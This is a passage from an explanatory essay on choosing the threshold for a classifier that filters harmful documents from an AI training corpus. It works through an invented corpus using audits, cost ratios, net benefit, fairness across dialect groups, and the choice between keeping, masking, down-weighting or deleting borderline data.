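| Above 0.9 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 50,000 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 200,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 20,000 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 1,000,000 | 3,000 | 30 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 10,000,000 | 15,000 | 15 | 10,000 |
| Below 0.01 | 88,700,000 | 44,350 | 5 | 10,000 |

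The estimated base rate is 0.1%, or 100,000 harmful documents in 100 million. Over two-thirds of the labels went to documents scoring below 0.01. The developer is very unlikely to remove these documents, and they make up 89% of the corpus, so even a tiny harmful share means many misses. If the developer had labelled only 1,000 of them, the sample would probably have contained no harmful documents. That result would be compatible with a harmful share of up to 0.3%, or 266,000 misses.

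With a threshold of 0.1, the filter catches an estimated 80,000 of the 100,000 harmful documents, a recall of 80%, give or take about 8 points. Estimating recall from a random sample with the same margin would require about 92,000 labels.

A filter can seem good if you don't check the examples below the threshold. Wei and colleagues built a filter from ten words typical of toxic comments and ran it on 1.7 million comments from news sites. Its accuracy was nearly 95% and its precision 58%, but it caught only a third of the toxic comments.

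### Steps 2 and 3: marginal precision and the cost ratio it implies

The audit gives the precision of each score band directly, and a band's precision is the marginal precision of lowering the threshold to include it. The developer therefore doesn't need calibrated scores. The scores in the invented corpus are far from calibrated, since half of the documents scoring above 0.9 are harmless.

Removing a band with precision p makes sense only if a miss is at least (1 − p) / p times as bad as a wrongful removal. The last column shows this ratio.

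| Threshold lowered to | Marginal precision | Overall precision | Recall | Smallest cost ratio that justifies the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 23% | 70% | 9 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 6.2% | 80% | 99 |
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 90% | 999 |
| 0 (removing everything) | 0.01% | 0.1% | 100% | about 8,900 |

A developer who sets the threshold at 0.1 removes a score band in which 1% of documents are harmful and keeps one in which 0.1% are. This choice implies that keeping a harmful document is at least 99 times, but less than 999 times, as bad as removing a harmless one. If that range seems absurd, there is reason to move the threshold.

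A quota is flawed because the ratio it implies depends on how many harmful documents the corpus contains. Suppose another corpus had a tenth as many harmful documents but the same scores for harmless ones. A quota that removed the top 1.3% of documents would then include a band with a precision of about 0.1%, which implies a ratio of about 1,000.

These ratios are estimates. Finding 30 harmful documents among 3,000 is compatible with a true precision of 0.7% to 1.4%, or a ratio of about 70 to 150. A band's precision is also an average, and documents scoring just above 0.1 are probably harmful less often than those just below 0.5. If the decision is close, the developer should split the band and label more of it. The required ratios are higher if some of the harmful documents make no difference to the model.

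### Step 4: compare thresholds by net benefit

Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed a way to compare medical tests that takes the consequences of errors into account. Its central measure is net benefit:

net benefit = recall × base rate − (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate) × w,

where w is the cost of a false positive divided by the cost of a miss. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare w to an exchange rate. A merchant who buys wine in euros and sells it in dollars has to convert one currency before calculating a profit, and w converts false positives into the same units as correct detections.

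Their main example is a group of men with raised PSA, 10% of whom have an aggressive cancer. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one such cancer considers a miss nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, so w is 1/9. A second test with 40% recall and 90% specificity has a net benefit of 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03, equivalent to finding three cancers per 100 men with no unnecessary biopsies. Biopsying every man has a net benefit of zero.

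For a filter, it is easier to multiply by the number of documents:

net benefit = correct removals − wrongful removals / R,

where R is the number of wrongful removals that are as bad as one miss. The table gives the results for the invented corpus.

| Threshold | R = 5 | R = 50 | R = 500 | R = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40,000 | 49,000 | 49,900 | 49,990 |
| 0.5 | 24,000 | 65,400 | 69,540 | 69,954 |
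| 0.1 | −164,000 | 55,600 | 77,560 | 79,756 |
| 0.01 | −2,152,000 | −134,200 | 67,580 | 87,758 |

With R at 500, filtering at a threshold of 0.1 is as good as removing 77,560 harmful documents and nothing else. A negative number means the corpus would be better without a filter.

The developer doesn't need an exact ratio. Of these four thresholds, 0.1 is the best for every ratio between 99 and 999. If the plausible range is 50 to 500 instead, the choice is a close one between 0.5 and 0.1. Choosing 0.1 would lose 9,800 units of net benefit if the true ratio were 50, and choosing 0.5 would lose 8,020 if it were 500.

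Vickers and colleagues advise picking the option with the highest net benefit even when its advantage is not statistically significant, just as a commuter would take the bus route that has been faster on average. They consider margins of error useful mainly for deciding whether to do more research, which for a filter would mean labelling more documents.

### Step 5: report the results for each group

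Suppose that 2 million of the documents are in a minority dialect and that a larger share of them are harmful. With the threshold at 0.1, the results might be:

| | Minority dialect | Other documents |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 2,000,000 | 98,000,000 |
| Base rate | 0.3% | 0.096% |
| Removal rate | 3.9% | 1.2% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 6.2% | 6.2% |
| Harmless documents removed | 3.7% | 1.2% |

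The audit in step 1 is too small to produce the first column. It would include about 39 harmful documents in the dialect, only one of them below the threshold, so the developer would have to label an extra sample of low-scoring documents in the dialect to measure recall.

Although recall and precision are the same for both groups, the filter removes three times as large a share of the dialect's harmless documents. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) explained a similar result for COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that its high-risk ratings were right equally often for both groups. Chouldechova used the formula linking recall, precision and base rate to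 show that both findings could be true, since 51% of black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of white defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about the scores themselves, whatever the threshold. Three fairness conditions can all hold only if the classifier is perfect or the base rates are equal. The conditions are that scores are calibrated within each group, that harmless items have the same average score in both groups, and that harmful items do too. Even meeting all three approximately requires a nearly perfect classifier or nearly equal base rates, so a somewhat better classifier does not solve the problem. According to *On Fairness and Calibration*, by Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, calibration is compatible with equalizing one error rate across groups, such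 as the miss rate.

### One threshold or several

A developer could remove harmless documents at the same rate from every group by giving each group its own threshold. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues argued against this approach in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), which studied decisions about detaining defendants. They proved that using one risk threshold for all defendants gives the best balance between preventing violent crime and detaining people. A single threshold also holds everyone to the same standard, whereas equalising false positive rates might mean detaining white defendants above a 10% risk and black defendants only above 20%. In data from Florida, they found that such rules could make the public substantially less safe.

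Their proof assumes that detaining one person is as harmful as detaining any other. It is less safe to assume that all harmless documents are equally valuable, since pages in a rare dialect may be harder to replace. In the invented corpus, raising the dialect's threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 would restore 59,400 harmless documents and let through 600 more harmful ones, or 99 harmless documents for each harmful one. If letting through a harmful document is 500 times as bad as removing an ordinary harmless one, the change is worthwhile only if a harmless document in the dialect is worth at least about five ordinary ones.

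The higher threshold would also replace one inequality with another. The filter would remove 0.7% of the dialect's harmless documents, compared with 1.2% of other harmless documents, but recall for the dialect would fall to 70%.

Which error rate to equalise depends on whether being flagged hurts or helps the people affected. Chouldechova analyses cases in which a high-risk rating brings a harsher penalty, but notes that some courts use such ratings to offer help. With ordinary writing, the harm comes from removal, so the share of harmless documents removed matters most. With images of child abuse, missing an image hurts the child in it, so unequal recall is the more serious problem. A single threshold is a sensible default, but a developer has good reason to depart from it if they can say why one group's documents are worth more, and by how much.

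### Keep, treat or delete

There is often a middle band of scores where neither keeping all the documents nor removing them all is a good choice. In the invented corpus, this band runs from 0.1 to 0.5 and contains 10,000 harmful documents and 990,000 harmless ones. Suppose a slower classifier, run only on this band, would catch 90% of the harmful documents and wrongly flag 5% of the harmless ones. The table compares the net benefit of keeping the whole band, removing it, and filtering it with the slower classifier, before subtracting the cost of running that classifier.

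| Cost ratio (R) | Keep the band | Use the second classifier | Delete the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | −900 | −188,000 |
| 50 | 0 | 8,010 | −9,800 |
| 500 | 0 | 8,901 | 8,020 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 8,990 | 9,802 |

The second classifier is the best option for any ratio between about 6 and 940. Its error rates have to be measured on documents in this band, because documents that confused one classifier may well confuse another. The 3,000 documents already labelled can serve as a test, but only 30 of them are harmful, so the estimate would be rough. If the classifier caught 27 of the 30, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 98%.

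Breast screening provides an example with measured results. In *Personalized breast cancer screening with selective addition of digital breast tomosynthesis*, Dahlblom, Tingberg and colleagues (2023) used data on 14,768 Swedish women who had both a standard mammogram and tomosynthesis, which finds more cancers but takes doctors longer to read. They calculated what would have happened if only women whose mammograms an AI system scored highly had also received tomosynthesis.

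| Who gets the second scan | Second scans | Extra cancers found | Extra false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women scoring above 9.0 out of 10 | 1,493 | 24 | 60 |
| Women scoring above 7.5 | 3,251 | 31 | 103 |
| Everyone | 14,768 | 41 | 250 |

Scanning the top tenth finds one extra cancer per 62 scans. Moving from a cut-off of 7.5 to scanning everyone takes about 1,150 scans per extra cancer. A second test is therefore most useful on a narrow band, and choosing that band means setting another threshold, based on how many extra cases each additional test finds.

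The developer can also keep the middle band but give it less weight in training. If harm and usefulness both shrink in proportion to the weight, halving it gives half the net benefit of deletion, so either keeping or deleting the band must be at least as good. Down-weighting can still be a reasonable hedge when the ratio is uncertain. Halving the weight would lose 4,900 units at a ratio of 50, where deletion would lose 9,800, but it would gain only 4,010 at a ratio of 500, where deletion would gain 8,020. Down-weighting could also be the best choice if harm rises more than proportionally with the weight.

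Masking lets the model read flagged passages without learning to produce them. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) found in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* that this made models better at recognising toxic content without making their output more toxic. Masking can also keep a lot of data that would be lost by discarding whole records. In one test of *Surprise Masking* (2026), a method for protecting private information, discarding every record that contained a flagged token left only 293 records.

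However, masking does not help when the damage comes from the passage's role as context. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) reports an experiment that replaced some tokens in the training text. The replacements did more damage as context for later predictions than as words to be predicted. Masking them repaired none of the damage, while marking them as unreliable repaired about 40%. Masking also requires labels for individual passages, and the model still uses computing power to process text it does not learn to produce.

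Masking therefore suits toxic language, while deletion is safer for the kind of precise knowledge that O'Brien and colleagues filtered out. For illegal images, deletion may be the only lawful choice.

### Pricing a catastrophe

Any threshold implies a ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a wrongful removal, even if the developer believes that nobody can put a number on a catastrophe, such as an epidemic that a model helped someone to start. A developer who refuses to name a ratio and sets the threshold at 0.01 still acts as if a miss were between 999 and about 8,900 times as bad as a wrongful removal. If a miss were infinitely bad, the only consistent choice would be to delete the whole corpus. Vickers and colleagues make the same point about medicine, where a predicted risk of 40% is useless to a doctor who cannot say whether that is high or low.

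People can also give ratios when the question is concrete. Boone and colleagues found that participants who would accept a median of 2,250 false positives to find one more cancer would accept only 6 to find one more polyp. Developers should likewise set a separate ratio for each type of harm. About a third of the participants who at first set no limit on false positives for cancer set one after being reminded of the dangers of follow-up.

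The objection is right that the ratio may be uncertain by a factor of thousands. A developer who wants to minimise expected damage should then use the average ratio, which can depend mostly on unlikely disasters. Suppose there is a 99% chance that a miss is 50 times as bad as a wrongful removal and a 1% chance that it is 100,000 times as bad. The average is about 1,050, which moves the best threshold in the invented corpus from 0.5 to 0.01. That threshold depends almost entirely on the 1%, which is a guess. Publishing the guess would at least let biologists and security experts argue about the right number.

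### The cost of an audit

Auditing a corpus of billions of documents is affordable, because the number of labels needed depends on how rare the harmful documents are and barely on the size of the corpus. A corpus ten times as large, with the same harmful share in each band, would need the same 64,350 labels. At a minute each, labeling them would take about 1,070 hours, or six months of work for one person. Documents that only a virologist can judge would take longer, but the audit would still cost little compared with training a large model.

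Language models can do much of the labelling. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses one to estimate the share of viewed content that breaks its rules. This costs about 95% less than human review. Pinterest also samples high-scoring items more often, so each batch of labels contains 6 to 11 times as many violations, and it corrects for this sampling in the estimate.

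The main danger, as Dobi and colleagues warn, is the labelling model's own false positives. In the lowest band of the invented corpus, a model that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless documents would flag about 44 of the 44,350 sampled, alongside at most 5 that are really harmful. A standard correction, which Dobi and colleagues also use, is

true share = (measured share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate).

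An estimate that relies on the labelling model's false positive rate works poorly here because that rate is about nine times the true share of harmful documents, so a small error in the rate would cause a large error in the estimate. Having people check every document the model flags is more reliable and means reading about 50 documents instead of 44,350. The count would still leave out harmful documents the model misses, but if its recall is 90%, the estimate is only about a tenth too low.

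The reply fails when harmful documents are extremely rare. At a base rate of one in a million, a developer would have to label a million random documents, on average, to find a harmful one. Marchant and Rubinstein's partial remedy is to use the labels from each batch to decide which documents to sample next. Their method performed at least as well as the alternatives in six of their seven tests. But relying too heavily on scores can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, sampling in proportion to the fourth power of the score made the margin of error 2.9 times as wide as sampling in proportion to the score, because harmful documents with low scores rarely entered the sample and each one that did had a very large effect on the estimate.
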